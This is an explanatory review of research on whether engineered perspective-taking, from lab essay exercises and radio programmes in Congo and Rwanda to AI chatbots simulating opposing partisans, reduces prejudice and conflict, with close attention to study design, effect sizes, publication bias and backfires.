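# Does engineered perspective-taking reduce intergroup conflict?

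## What these interventions try to change, and how a study can tell

Engineered perspective-taking uses an exercise, an encounter or a machine to get people to see a situation as members of another group see it. In the simplest versions, which take a few minutes, a psychologist asks students to write a short essay as if they were an immigrant or an old man. Others take a school year, or a football season in which Christians and Muslims play on one team. The newest are chatbots that answer as a supporter of whichever party the user dislikes. Sponsors generally want groups in conflict to treat each other better, not just to feel a moment of sympathy, and several hundred experiments now have some bearing on whether that happens.

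Cost used to keep most of these efforts small. A guided meeting between hostile groups needs a room, a trained facilitator and two sets of people willing to turn up, while software needs none of these. Sway, a chat platform that pairs students who disagree and adds an AI facilitator to every conversation, has hosted over 14,000 discussions on more than 100 campuses since summer 2024, according to Heterodox Academy's *Facilitating Constructive Disagreement at Scale*, a notice for a talk by Sway's founder. Sway has several rivals, and in *The Disagreement Lab*, Tech and Social Cohesion (2026) announced public sessions to try out four such tools and asked both what works and what doesn't. Little in the technology prevents these tools from hosting millions of conversations, and at that scale even a very small benefit or harm per person could matter.

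Early trials give no reason to assume that using AI makes these exercises more effective. In *Divergent Paths to Depolarization* (2026), participants argued for or against their own view on a political issue, either with a chatbot or alone in an essay. Overall, the chatbot versions did not consistently lead to better attitudes toward opponents than the essays did.

### Imagining, asking, telling, meeting

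Psychologists call the group a person belongs to the *ingroup*, and a group they don't belong to an *outgroup*. *Perspective-taking* in the strict sense means imagining another person's thoughts, feelings or situation. It can include physical exercises. In one of the 418 experiments reviewed in *Prejudice Reduction* (Paluck, Porat and colleagues, 2021), participants climbed a staircase in stiff knee pads to find out what old age is like.

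*Perspective-getting* means learning the other person's view by asking or listening. *Through a looking glass darkly*, a review of how people judge each other's mental states, recommends it as the most widely effective route to accuracy, since it removes the guessing. In *perspective-giving*, a person tells a member of the other group about his or her own experience and is heard. Real programmes often mix these. Earlier field experiments had combined strategies in a single conversation, so it was unclear which of them reduced prejudice. Kalla and Broockman (2023) set out to separate them in *Which Narrative Strategies Durably Reduce Prejudice?*

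*Empathic concern* is sympathy or compassion for someone in need. It differs from understanding what that person thinks. A person can feel sorry for a refugee and be wrong about what the refugee wants, and a skilled interrogator may understand a prisoner very well without feeling any sympathy.

*Intergroup contact* is personal interaction between members of different groups. Lowe (2025), in *Has Intergroup Contact Delivered?*, adds that it should happen under favourable conditions, such as equal status and a common goal. Contact may involve a lot of perspective-getting or none. Teammates of different religions, for example, can play a whole season without discussing religion.

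### The chain that designers assume

Most of these designs share the expectation that the exercise will produce empathic concern or correct false beliefs, that people will then feel more warmly toward the outgroup and behave differently toward its members, and that conflict will decline as a result. *GroupEnvoy* (2026) describes a chatbot that speaks for an absent outgroup, and it presents a typical version of this sequence. Contact through the chatbot should reduce anxiety and improve attitudes, which should make people more willing to meet the real outgroup. The proposed sequence ends there and does not include changes in behavior or a decline in conflict.

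A chain of this kind loses strength along the way even when every link holds. Suppose an exercise improves people's beliefs about the outgroup by 0.5 standard deviations, each standard deviation of better belief adds 0.3 of warmth, and each standard deviation of warmth adds 0.3 of better behaviour. In a simple linear model the effects multiply, and behaviour moves by 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.045 standard deviations, which most studies are too small to detect. (The numbers are invented, though not unusually pessimistic.)

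Imagining another person's perspective does not always lead to understanding it. In *Perspective Mistaking*, Eyal, Steffel and Epley (2018) described accuracy tests to 336 people, such as reading emotions from faces or predicting a partner's taste in films. About 68% expected that people told to imagine the other person's perspective would score higher. Across 25 experiments, people given that instruction did not. They relied less on their own viewpoint, but their judgments became no more accurate. Overall accuracy fell slightly if anything, while confidence occasionally rose. In the final experiment, talking to the other person did improve accuracy. These results are a serious problem for any exercise that promises insight through imagination alone, but less so for one that aims only at sympathy, which the experiments did not set out to test.

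The step from more accurate beliefs to warmer feelings has more support, though whether beliefs are what matters is disputed. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity*, Lira Luttges, Castelo and colleagues (2026) had 500 Americans talk for ten minutes with a chatbot posing as a typical supporter of the other party. Participants whose beliefs about that party became more accurate also warmed to it more. This is a correlation, and the warming may have come first. Lira Luttges and colleagues also cite evidence against their own account, an older and much larger analysis of contact studies that gave more weight to reduced anxiety and increased empathy than to knowledge.

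Attitudes and behaviour also don't always change together, and sometimes only behaviour improves. In northern Nigeria, Christian and Muslim men who shared a 16-week computer course discriminated less against each other in experimental games afterwards, although their prejudiced attitudes had not changed. Paluck and colleagues found the same pattern in other field experiments and had no settled explanation for it. They raise the possibility that behaviour later slips back to match the old attitudes, and that nobody measured for long enough to see it.

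### A ladder of outcomes

Each link can fail separately, so success at one is weak evidence of success at the next. It helps to sort outcomes by how close they are to conflict itself.

| Outcome | What a researcher might record |
|---|---|
| Feelings toward one person | How much a player likes a teammate from the other group |
| Attitudes toward the group | A *feeling thermometer*: a rating from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm) of feelings toward, say, all immigrants |
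| Costly behaviour | Whether someone gives up money, time or comfort, for instance by choosing a real conversation with an opponent when an easier option is on offer |
| Discrimination or violence | Whether landlords turn outgroup tenants away, or whether neighbours attack each other |

The table orders outcomes by what is at stake, not by the sequence in which people change, as the Nigerian course shows. Most research measures outcomes near the top of the table. Two-thirds of the outcomes that Paluck and colleagues catalogued were survey questions about attitudes or beliefs, and only 7% were behaviour of any kind. They also found almost no tests of imagined contact in places where real meetings are impossible, such as conflict zones, although its inventors intended it for such places.

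### Party dislike is not ethnic or armed conflict

Much of the recent evidence, including nearly all the evidence on chatbots, concerns Democrats and Republicans. These studies usually measure *affective polarization*, meaning dislike of people who support the opposing party, as distinct from disagreement over policy. There are two reasons not to read a fall in that dislike as a small step away from civil violence.

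In *Megastudy testing 25 treatments to reduce antidemocratic attitudes and partisan animosity*, Voelkel, Stagnaro, Chu and colleagues (2024) tested 25 short online treatments on 32,059 Americans. In the control group, animosity toward the other party averaged 68 on a 100-point scale, and support for partisan violence averaged 11. Twenty-three treatments reduced animosity, but only five reduced support for violence, by at most 2.8 points. The treatment that reduced animosity most, a video of friendly contact between people with opposed politics, ranked only seventh for reducing support for violence. The treatments that reduced support for violence most corrected false beliefs about the other side or showed politicians endorsing democratic rules.

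Earlier studies had suggested the same. Chu, Stagnaro and colleagues (2023) tested interventions on 8,385 people in *Interventions reducing affective polarization do not improve anti-democratic attitudes*. In one exercise, Scientific American reported, people thought of a friend from the other party. This made them less hostile but did not change their support for undemocratic acts. *Does Affective Polarization Undermine Democratic Norms or Accountability?* covers five experiments with 12,341 participants. The researchers reduced partisan dislike by about as much as it had grown over three decades, and found little change except in answers to general questions about personal relations.

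The separation is not total, since Voelkel and colleagues also found that treatments which reduced animosity tended to reduce support for undemocratic candidates. *Does affective polarization contribute to democratic backsliding in America?*, a review, finds little evidence of a direct link but still considers efforts against polarization worthwhile, because dislike probably makes democratic government harder to run. Party dislike may therefore be worth reducing for its own sake, but it is a poor proxy for violence.

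The other reason comes from research on ethnic violence. In *Ethnic and Nationalist Violence*, Brubaker and Laitin (1998) argue that violence is a distinct form of conflict with its own causes, not just what happens when hostility becomes intense enough. They knew of no strong evidence that more intense conflict leads to more violence, and they pointed out that ethnic violence is rare compared with the number of places where it could occur. The causes they discuss include weak states and organizers who recruit young men already used to violence. *Violence and the Social Construction of Ethnic Identity*, a review of case studies by James Fearon and David Laitin, raises the possibility that many participants are settling local or personal scores that have little to do with ethnic hatred. If that is right, an exercise could make the average member of each group feel warmer toward the other without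 affecting the people or motives behind the killing.

The same difficulty applies in milder form to the United States. *It's Probably as Bad as It Can Get* (Berman, 2025) cites an estimate by the researcher Sean Westwood that fewer than 2% of Americans find political murder acceptable. An average score on a feeling thermometer contains almost no information about this group.

### How a trial isolates the effect

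*Random assignment* means that chance decides who gets the exercise and who goes into a comparison group. With enough people, the two groups start out alike, so a later difference comes from the exercise. A before-and-after comparison lacks this protection. The 500 people in the ten-minute chatbot study rated the other party 4.3 points warmer after talking to the bot, but the study had no comparison group, so some of the rise could have come from answering the same question twice. A comparison group is also the only way to recognize a *backfire*, a worsening relative to people who did not get the exercise. Even with random assignment, the groups can stop being alike if people who hated the exercise drop out before the last survey.

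An *active control* is a comparison activity that matches the treatment in everything except the element being tested. In a separate experiment, Lira Luttges and colleagues had 679 Democrats either talk with a chatbot playing a Republican, talk with a chatbot about cats and dogs, or play the video game Space Invaders. Warmth toward Republicans averaged 29.2, 17.0 and 17.1 respectively. The pleasure of talking with a chatbot cannot explain the result, because the group that discussed cats and dogs had that too. The design does not rule out a *demand effect*, in which participants guess what the researchers hope to find and answer accordingly. Someone who has just spent ten minutes asking a Republican chatbot about its views can guess this more easily than someone who has been playing Space Invaders.

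To compare results across different scales, researchers divide the gap between treated and control groups by the outcome's standard deviation, which measures how widely people's answers spread. The result is the *effect size*, written d, g or SD. Lowe calculates an average effect size of 0.08 for contact. For a yes-or-no outcome with a share *p* of people saying yes, the standard deviation is √(*p*(1 − *p*)). If half say yes, the standard deviation is √(0.5 × 0.5) = 0.5, so an effect of 0.08 raises the share by 0.08 × 0.5 = 0.04, from 50% to 54%. On a feeling thermometer with a standard deviation of about 21 points, a typical value, the same effect is less than 2 points.

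*Publication bias* arises because striking results are more likely to be published than dull ones. A small study can reach statistical significance only if its estimate is large, so the small studies that get published tend to be those that overestimated the effect. In their review, Paluck and colleagues found that experiments with 25 or fewer people in the treatment group had an average effect of 0.61, against 0.19 for those with 78 or more. Bias seems a better explanation for this gap than stronger treatments in the small studies, because the large field experiments in the review, some of which ran for months, also found modest effects.

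The main remedy is *preregistration*, in which researchers publicly fix their main outcomes and analysis before they see any results. This stops them from measuring ten outcomes and building the paper around the one that changed. Registration also makes it possible to count missing studies. Lowe identified 53 eligible contact experiments in public registries and could find results for 41 of them. In the decade that Paluck and colleagues reviewed, only 8% of experiments had a preregistration, open data or both.

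*Generalization* is the spread of an effect from the people met to their group as a whole. Whether a study finds it depends partly on what the researcher asks. A count of a participant's outgroup friends may include people the programme introduced, so it can rise even if the participant's view of everyone else in the group stays the same. One likeable teammate would less easily raise a thermometer rating of immigrants in general. Lowe finds that contact has noticeably weaker effects on measures that ask about the group in general.

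*Fade-out* is when an effect shrinks after the exercise ends, and most studies stop too early to observe it. Among 319 experiments on brief, cheap treatments, Paluck and colleagues found that 8% measured any outcome a day or more later, and 1% a month later. When researchers do follow up, they often find that the effect has faded. *Why Depolarization is Hard* (2025), which pools 77 treatments meant to reduce dislike of the other party, reports an average improvement of 5.4 points on a 101-point scale and finds that it decays within two weeks. Its two large experiments tested giving several treatments in one sitting and repeating treatments over time, but neither approach made the improvement substantially larger or longer-lasting.

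## Laboratory instructions to imagine another person's life

In the simplest laboratory test of perspective-taking, the only treatment is a sentence or two of instructions. Galinsky and Moskowitz (2000), in *Perspective-taking*, ran three experiments of this kind, using an essay task that many researchers have since used.

### A day in an old man's life

In the first experiment, 37 undergraduates came to the laboratory one at a time and saw a photograph of an old man sitting near a newspaper stand. The experimenter said the study was about working out life events from a picture, and gave each student about five minutes to write about a typical day in the man's life. Students were randomly assigned to one of three conditions. About a third got no further instructions, another third were told to keep stereotypes out of their thoughts, and the rest were told to imagine the day "as if you were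 that person, looking at the world through his eyes".

Two raters, who did not know which instructions each student had followed, scored the essays from 1 to 9. The average stereotyping score was 6.8 with no instructions, 5.4 when students suppressed stereotypes and 4.4 when they imagined being the man. Students who imagined being him also wrote about him most positively. In a later word-recognition task, the students who had suppressed stereotypes, but not those who had imagined being the man, recognized words such as "lonely" and "stubborn" unusually quickly, a sign that the stereotype was still active in their minds.

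An essay is a doubtful measure of attitudes here, because the instructions tell people how to write it. The second experiment therefore used trait ratings. Eighty-two students rated themselves on 90 traits and then wrote the essay. After about 15 minutes of unrelated questionnaires, they rated elderly people in general on the same traits, in what they believed was a separate study. Students who had imagined being the old man rated the elderly as more like themselves. Their two sets of ratings differed by an average of 1.66 points on a seven-point scale, compared with 1.91 for students given no instructions. They also rated the elderly lower on stereotypical traits such as weakness and dullness (3.99 compared with 4.53).

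Galinsky and Moskowitz attribute this to *self-other overlap*. Imagining yourself as someone else brings your self-image to mind, and you then apply part of it to that person's whole group. When they adjusted for overlap, the difference in stereotyping was no longer significant. This result fits their explanation but doesn't establish it, because they did not vary overlap independently.

The third experiment used a group that nobody had any opinion about. After a dot-counting task, a computer told all 40 students that they tended to overestimate. Ten of them wrote about a day in the life of an "underestimator". Ten others went straight to rating both groups on traits such as kindness and honesty, and on a scale from 10 to 70 they put overestimators 10 points above underestimators. Among the ten who had imagined being an underestimator, the difference was 0.8. Galinsky and Moskowitz conclude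 that the exercise raised opinions of the outgroup. On these ratings that is only partly right. Compared with students who wrote nothing, the imaginers rated the outgroup 4.2 points higher and their own group 5.0 points lower. (A separate measure, of how favourable the trait words seemed when applied to each group, fits their conclusion better.)

Two of these three experiments had 10 to 13 students per group, well within the range where Paluck and colleagues found inflated effects. The researchers took every measurement in the same session as the essay, and the students were not in conflict with the people they were imagining.

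### How the control group created a benefit

Another long series of experiments measures sympathy for one person in trouble. According to McCullough (2019), in *Empathy*, the social psychologist Ezra Stotland started the series in 1969. The best-known versions come from the psychologist Daniel Batson. Participants typically read one of three instructions, then listen to a broadcast interview with someone who has suffered a misfortune. *Imagine-other* instructions ask them to imagine how the interviewee feels. *Imagine-self* instructions ask them to imagine how they would feel if the same thing had happened to them. *Remain-objective* instructions ask them to stay "objective and detached" and not to dwell on the interviewee's feelings. Afterwards, participants rate how sympathetic, compassionate or tender they feel, and the average of these ratings is their score for empathic concern.

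The instructions for the old-man essay are imagine-self instructions. They tell people to put themselves in the man's place and, like others of this kind, raise feelings of distress.

Batson used these instructions to test whether sympathy makes people help for unselfish reasons. The test requires two groups that differ in sympathy, but it doesn't matter whether one instruction raised sympathy or the other lowered it, so many experimenters ran only an imagine group and an objective group. Anyone who wants to use the instructions to make people more sympathetic, however, needs to know which of the two happened.

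In *Is Empathy the Default Response to Suffering?*, McAuliffe, Carter, Berhane and colleagues (2020) separated the two possibilities with a *meta-analysis*, which statistically pools results from many experiments. They collected 177 comparisons from 85 papers. In the table, a positive number means the first group felt more empathic concern.

| Groups compared | Number of comparisons | Difference (g) |
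|---|---|---|
| Imagine-other and remain-objective | 107 | 0.68 |
| Imagine-self and remain-objective | 17 | 0.56 |
| No instructions and remain-objective | 13 | 0.45 |
| Imagine-other and imagine-self | 19 | 0.12 |
| Imagine-other and no instructions | 18 | 0.08 (not significant) |

The remaining three comparisons, too few to pool, were between imagine-self instructions and no instructions. Two of the effects were close to zero and one was negative. People without instructions felt about as much sympathy as people trying to imagine the victim's feelings, while people trying to be objective felt clearly less.

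A preregistered experiment that McAuliffe and others published in 2018 shows how much the choice of control group matters, because it included both a remain-objective group and a group given no instructions. Compared with the no-instructions group, sympathy was 0.19 standard deviations higher in the imagine-other group, a difference too small to distinguish from chance, and 0.51 lower in the remain-objective group. A researcher who had run only the imagine-other and remain-objective groups would have found a gap of 0.69 and could easily have credited all of it to imagining, when nearly three-quarters of it came from people holding back their sympathy.

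Perspective-taking instructions might still increase empathy slightly, so McCullough, who co-wrote the meta-analysis, goes a little too far in concluding that they do not. For imagine-other instructions against no instructions, the 95% confidence interval, the range of values reasonably compatible with the data, runs from −0.02 to 0.17, and none of the 18 studies was large enough to detect an effect of 0.08 reliably. McAuliffe and colleagues estimated the effect with nine methods, most of them designed to correct for publication bias, and all nine estimates fell between 0.03 and 0.10.

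A bigger reservation is that participants were nearly always asked to imagine a single victim who deserved help, and the participants were mostly students in North America and Western Europe. If people already feel a lot of sympathy for a blameless stranger, an instruction to imagine that person's life can add little. It might do more for someone they dislike. Some experiments have found a boost among participants who score low on agreeableness or everyday empathy, which is consistent with this.

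There is too little evidence on outgroups to settle this. Researchers clearly presented the victim as an outgroup member in only 41 of the 177 comparisons. When the comparison group received no instructions, imagining had a less positive effect on sympathy for outgroup victims than for others, and may have lowered it. But this pattern did not appear in the much larger set of comparisons with remain-objective instructions, and McAuliffe and colleagues treat it as a false positive. They call for large experiments in which relatively callous people observe relatively unsympathetic victims, which would be much closer to the situation in a real conflict.

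More sympathy would not always help. In a 1995 experiment by Batson and others, people told to imagine how a needy person felt were more likely to favour that person unfairly than people told to remain objective. In a dispute, such sympathy could easily go to the side with the more moving story.

### Attitudes and behaviour toward the group

Sympathy for one victim is quite different from an attitude toward a group. In *Do You See What I See?*, a doctoral thesis at Flinders University in Australia, Buonaiuto (2024) pooled 147 studies with 21,841 participants that measured how perspective-taking affected attitudes, behaviour or feelings of closeness toward an outgroup.

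Attitudes improved by 0.19 standard deviations, or about 4 points on a typical feeling thermometer. The average effect on behaviour, such as donating money, signing a petition or sitting closer to an outgroup member, was 0.09 and not significant. This is weak evidence that behaviour stays the same, because only 18 comparisons measured it and the confidence interval, from −0.05 to 0.24, includes the effect found for attitudes. The largest effect, 0.31, was on feelings of closeness to the outgroup or overlap with it, which Buonaiuto calls solidarity. Galinsky and Moskowitz had described this kind of change.

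Buonaiuto also compared the average effects of different types of instruction on attitudes and behaviour together. The effect was 0.07 for imagine-self instructions, which was not significant, 0.24 for imagining one member of the outgroup, and 0.39 for imagining the group as a whole. In one set of experiments by the psychologists Barth and Stürmer, for example, some participants had to imagine what a 17-year-old named Katundu had gone through in Namibia, while others had to imagine what the Herero people there had.

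Psychologists had disagreed about which kind of instruction should work better. Jacquie Vorauer favoured imagine-self, arguing that people who try to picture an outgroup member's thoughts start to wonder what that person thinks of them and become defensive. Batson, Mark Davis and others had found that people who imagine themselves in trouble attend to themselves or their own distress, which leaves less attention for the other person. The averages fit Batson and Davis better, but they come from different studies with different outgroups and outcomes, so they are not a clean test. The figure of 0.39 is based on 16 comparisons and does not differ significantly from the 0.24 for imagining an individual. When Barth and Stürmer compared the two directly, imagining the group produced more support for reconciliation in one experiment and no more in two others.

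The average effect of 0.07 for imagine-self is hard to interpret for another reason. Buonaiuto quotes the old-man essay as a typical imagine-self instruction, but writing tasks such as the day-in-the-life essay had an average effect of 0.34, the highest of any format. Perhaps many of the essay studies used imagine-other wording, or perhaps computer avatars, which had no average effect on attitudes and behaviour, lowered the imagine-self average. Either way, it would be a mistake to read 0.07 as the effect of the essay.

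The overall figure of 0.19 should also be treated with caution. Buonaiuto required every study to have a control group but did not compare results by type of control, so the average may include some remain-objective groups, which have the problem that McAuliffe and colleagues identified. About three-quarters of the variation between studies was not due to chance, so the average conceals large differences. A standard test also pointed to publication bias, but the plot of results suggested that the bias might run in both directions, so the true average is not necessarily lower.

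The largest gap is the lack of follow-up in about 93% of the studies, and 76% recruited only students. The 0.19 therefore mostly reflects how students answered questions shortly after an exercise. Only four studies took place in Israel or Palestine.

The meta-analysis does not appear to have been published in a journal. Flinders University still lists the project as active, under the title *When will people take the perspective of other group members?*, and gives somewhat different totals (91 papers and 28,917 participants). A similarly named journal article, *When Will People Engage in Perspective‐Taking?* (2026), reports two surveys that match an earlier chapter of the thesis. In the larger survey, of 886 people, those who felt more threatened by how different a group was from them said they were less willing and less able to take its perspective. Surveys of this kind can't show whether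 the sense of threat or the reluctance came first. But if the pattern holds, the people a peace programme most needs to reach will often decline the exercise or do it without real effort.

Telling people to take another person's perspective may not be enough. *Measured but not induced perspective-taking predicts success in coalition Formation* (2025) reports that, in experiments where people bargained over coalitions to cut carbon emissions, instructions led to better outcomes only when participants actively engaged in perspective-taking. The instructions were randomly assigned but engagement was not, so the people who engaged may have been more cooperative to begin with.

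### Guessing and asking

None of these outcomes shows whether anyone understood the outgroup better. Eyal and colleagues found that talking to people improved accuracy but imagining their perspective did not. They explain that psychologists had so often expected imagining to work because experiments had shown that it reduces stereotyping or reliance on one's own viewpoint, and either effect is easy to mistake for better understanding.

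In the old-man essay study, for example, students who imagined being the man rated the elderly less stereotypically, but nobody asked any elderly people what they were like. Eyal and colleagues point out that stereotypes about age are among the more accurate ones, so a young person who sets them aside may judge an old person less accurately. Seeing others as more like yourself also misleads you when they are different, though it helps when they are similar. In one study, married people would have predicted their partner's preferences better by assuming that their partner agreed with them.

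Researchers also tend to pick issues on which two groups are known to disagree. If a study asks Democrats about Republicans only on issues that divide the parties, any instruction that makes people assume less agreement will improve their scores, even if they have learned nothing about Republicans. Eyal and colleagues compare this to betting on a two-headed coin. Someone who stops favouring tails will win more often without getting any better at predicting coin tosses. A proper test has to include both issues on which the groups agree and issues on which they disagree, and check whether people can tell them apart.

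*Perspective-getting*, or asking people what they think instead of imagining it, can bring in new information, while imagination rearranges what a person already believes about the other side. Epley therefore argues in *Be Mindwise*, an extract from a book on how people read each other's minds, that people and countries in conflict should ask and listen. An opponent may lie or refuse to answer, and one person's answer may not represent the group. But the asker can follow a wrong answer with another question, whereas a wrong guess may go unnoticed, since according to *Through a looking glass darkly* people seem largely unable to tell when their way of reading someone's mind is effective.

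A defender of the laboratory exercises can reply that they do not need to make people's understanding more accurate. People do not need to know exactly what an old man or an immigrant thinks to treat him decently, and if a mistaken picture makes them kinder, the exercise has worked. Part of this reply is clearly right. The ten students who wrote about underestimators stopped favouring their own group, even though they could not have gained any insight into underestimators, because the experimenters had invented the group. In *Perspective Taking Reduces Intergroup Bias in Visual Representations of Faces*, people who had taken an outgroup's perspective produced less biased pictures of its members' faces, with differences centred on the mouth and on signs of smiling. That result does not depend on their knowing more about the group either.

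Buonaiuto's results allow a rougher test. If attitudes improved because people were better informed, narratives and videos about the outgroup should improve them more than writing an essay, which may start from only a photograph. The average effects were 0.22 for narratives, 0.20 for videos and 0.34 for writing tasks. The differences were not significant, and the studies varied in many other ways, but these results give no sign that attitudes need new information to improve.

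Imagining another person's life can therefore improve attitudes towards their group, at least on the day of the exercise. But the average effect on behaviour is uncertain, and hardly any of these studies checked whether the kinder attitude lasted. It might not survive a first meeting with real members of the outgroup who want something quite different from what the participant had imagined. That is a guess these experiments don't settle, but it would be easy to test. Researchers could randomly assign people to imagine an outgroup member's views, ask about them or do neither, and then measure attitudes and how accurately participants understand those views, both before and after a real meeting.

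Some uses of perspective-taking, such as negotiation, depend on judging the other person accurately. Eyal and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which people who took an opponent's perspective in competitive negotiations overestimated how selfish the opponent would be. A negotiator who makes that mistake may never propose a deal that the other side would have accepted.

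## A peace talk show in eastern Congo and other backfires

Writing an essay about an old man's day is a private exercise that probably does students no harm even if it doesn't help them. In eastern Congo, broadcasters took a bolder approach during an ongoing armed conflict, airing a talk show that urged listeners to consider other groups' views and discuss the conflict with people they knew. After a year, listeners were less tolerant than people who had not been offered the show.

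### The same soap opera, with and without a talk show

The experiment appears in *Is it better not to talk?* (2010) by Paluck, who later led the review of 418 prejudice experiments. It covered six broadcast regions whose signals did not overlap, all of which aired a soap opera about conflict and cooperation. One storyline followed two young people from different ethnic backgrounds who fall in love, according to *Mass Media, Behaviour Change & Peacebuilding* (Silva, Bothen and colleagues, 2022), a review of peace broadcasting. Psychologists call this *extended contact*, because the listener, without meeting anyone, hears someone from one group get on well with someone from another.

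Paluck randomly chose three of the six regions to also receive the talk show, which aired live as an extra segment. She stratified the draw by choosing at random within sets of similar regions. The other three regions received only the soap opera, as an active control.

Moehler (2013), in *Democracy, Governance and Randomised Media Assistance*, explains how Paluck measured the results. Interviewers asked people about the amount and quality of their discussions and their feelings toward groups they disliked. Paluck measured aid by how much salt respondents chose to donate to needy members of an outgroup, then sorted the reasons they volunteered for giving or not giving to see how often they mentioned grievances.

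The talk show prompted discussion, but its listeners reported more conflict in their discussions than people who heard only the soap opera, and they expressed less tolerance. They were also less likely to help people they disliked, and more likely to cite a grievance as the reason. According to an early summary of the results that the economist Chris Blattman quoted on a blog, discussion somewhat improved democratic attitudes but made people more inclined to see violence as useful in politics.

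Demand effects can't easily explain this, because listeners would have known which answers a peace programme was meant to encourage, and they gave the opposite ones. A more serious alternative is that a year of open argument made people franker about hostility they already felt. That might explain the survey answers, but it explains the salt donations less well.

Silva and colleagues are right to cite the experiment as a warning that well-meant media can do damage. However, they blame the soap opera and treat the talk show as having made the damage worse. Because every region aired the soap opera, the experiment can't show whether it helped, harmed or did nothing. Nor can it show that the soap opera did good and the talk show cancelled it.

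### What six regions can establish

There are 20 ways to choose three regions out of six. If the talk show had no effect, the three least tolerant regions would still have received it in one of those 20 draws, and the three most tolerant in another. So even a perfect split between the two sets of regions would have a 2/20, or 10%, probability of arising by chance, counting results in either direction. Researchers usually require less than 5%. Stratifying makes the two sets more alike but leaves fewer possible draws. If the regions had formed three matched pairs, for instance, only 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 draws would have been possible.

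Analysing individuals instead of regions gives a larger sample, but people in one region share news, leaders and militias, so their answers are not independent. Researchers usually correct for this by dividing the number of interviews by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of people interviewed per region and ρ is the share of the variation in answers that lies between regions. In an invented example with 100 interviews in each of six regions and a ρ of 0.05, the divisor is 5.95, so the 600 interviews carry about as much information as 101 independent ones.

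The practical worry is that something else happened in one of the three talk-show regions that year, such as a massacre or a wave of displacement. Stratifying can't guard against events after the draw. Tolerance, grievances and donations all moved the same way, which is reassuring, but less than it seems, because a bad year in one region would move all three together.

The talk show was also randomized by region, while individuals chose whether to listen. About 30% of people in North and South Kivu listened to the soap opera in 2007, according to *Assessing Impact, Evaluating Adaptability* (Kogen 2014), an evaluation written for the soap opera's producer, Radio La Benevolencija. If the talk show attracted people with more grievances to air, a comparison between listeners in the two sets of regions would partly reflect who tuned in. The research organization 3ie, which catalogues evaluations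 of development programmes, lists the study as a randomized trial in its evidence map on independent media but as quasi-experimental in its *Building Peaceful Societies* map, and each label describes part of the design.

Blattman asked how much the result depended on the presenter and the topics, which is impossible to tell from one talk show. The experiment is good evidence that a programme of this kind can do harm, but a poor basis for estimating how much harm the next one would do.

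### Was perspective-taking to blame?

The talk show asked people to consider outgroup perspectives and also to discuss the conflict. No region got one without the other, so we can't tell from the experiment which did the damage. Paluck's subtitle includes the term *group polarization*, the tendency of people who already lean one way to lean further after talking among themselves. Listeners could have ignored every request to imagine the other side's perspective and still become angrier after hearing their neighbours list what the other side had done.

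Two related radio experiments help narrow this down. In Rwanda, Paluck had some groups listen for a year to a soap opera about reconciliation and others to one about health (*Reducing intergroup prejudice and conflict using the media*, 2009). In Juba, South Sudan, Paluck and others randomly varied what groups heard over one day and whether they discussed it. The changes reported below are as Moehler describes them.

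| Place | What chance decided | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Rwanda | Whether a group heard about reconciliation or health | Personal beliefs stayed the same, but ideas of proper conduct shifted and people cooperated more |
| Eastern Congo | Whether a region got the talk show on top of the soap opera | More discussion, less tolerance, less aid |
| Juba | Which radio segments a group heard, and whether it discussed them | Discussion increased donations and volunteering and improved attitudes to democracy, but worsened attitudes to women in politics |

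The Juba results are the most useful because discussion helped on one topic and hurt on another. Group polarization would produce this pattern if people arrived fairly friendly to democracy and fairly doubtful about women in office. Other media experiments also fit this explanation. Silva and colleagues describe a Mexican radio series on violence against women that made people more likely to sign a petition, but only if they had listened in a group. An Egyptian television show improved attitudes towards women running businesses, but the improvement disappeared when the viewer's friends had also watched it. Silva and colleagues suggest that talking about the show may have revealed the friends' disapproval.

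The Rwandan and Congolese experiments tested different programs at different stages of conflict, so it is misleading to contrast them, as people often do, as a success and a failure of the same method. The Rwandan experiment compared a peace soap opera with a different soap opera, while the Congolese one tested a talk show. The Rwandan listeners were living in the aftermath of a genocide, and many of the Congolese were still in danger.

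Whether perspective-taking works may depend heavily on whether people are still in danger. *Do Mass Media Interventions Effectively Promote Peace in Contexts of Ongoing Violence?* (2015) reports a field experiment with 1,522 people in North and South Kivu. The researchers reminded some participants of a peace drama before asking them questions. The reminder made people more aware that other groups had suffered too, and less inclined to keep their distance from them. But it also increased support for conforming to leaders and reduced the belief that discussion between groups can solve a community's problems. The researchers argue that methods that work after violence may not work during it. The experiment tested a reminder and not the drama itself, so it provides little evidence about the effects of listening for months.

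Kogen explains that Radio La Benevolencija's dramas used invented places and tribes so that guilty or frightened listeners could think about violence without feeling accused. The fiction probably does much less to prevent defensiveness once a talk show gets neighbours discussing the actual conflict. This is a guess about what went wrong, but it could be tested by giving some regions a talk show that stays with the fictional villages and others one that moves on to local events.

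### Worry, threat and clashing values

Psychologists have proposed several ways perspective-taking could do harm, even when someone does it alone. One is worry about what the outgroup thinks of you, which was Vorauer's reason for preferring imagine-self instructions. Vorauer's *Empathy and Concern with Negative Evaluation in Intergroup Relations* (2019) argues that this worry helps explain why empathy can worsen attitudes and behaviour, and recommends designing exercises to keep the worry low.

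The best-known experiment on this is by Vorauer and Sasaki (2009), in which White Canadians watched a documentary about the hardships of a Native Canadian woman. Among those who expected to be blamed for the situation of Native Canadians, participants who took her perspective kept their stereotypes and became less willing to meet a First Nations person. Only the drop in willingness is a backfire, but summaries of this literature often treat the unchanged stereotypes as one too.

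In *It's All About the Self*, Sassenrath and colleagues propose more broadly that perspective-taking backfires when it threatens a person's self-image. The threat can come from trying to adopt the outlook of someone who seems too different, or from seeing oneself in an unflattering light, as in Vorauer's case. It can also come from succeeding at taking the other person's perspective. Someone who imagines an alcoholic's day may notice how much of it resembles his own, and dislike the alcoholic more for it.

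This last possibility is the opposite of what Galinsky and Moskowitz found. Their students rated the elderly more kindly after coming to see them as more like themselves. Overlap may therefore help or hurt depending on what people find they have in common. The theory's weakness is that it can explain almost any bad result afterwards, because it allows for harm both when the other person is too different and when the resemblance is too close. Sassenrath and colleagues do derive predictions from it, but a convincing test would have to measure the threat beforehand or randomly assign people to experience it. They base their case on other people's findings rather than on a single experiment of their own.

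The strongest experimental evidence of a backfire comes from *Perspective Taking and Self-Persuasion*, in which Catapano and colleagues report three preregistered experiments with 2,734 participants in total. It is well established that people become more open to the other side when they write arguments against their own opinion. But participants who took an opponent's perspective before writing were less receptive to the opposing view afterwards, and changed their own attitude less, than those who wrote without doing so.

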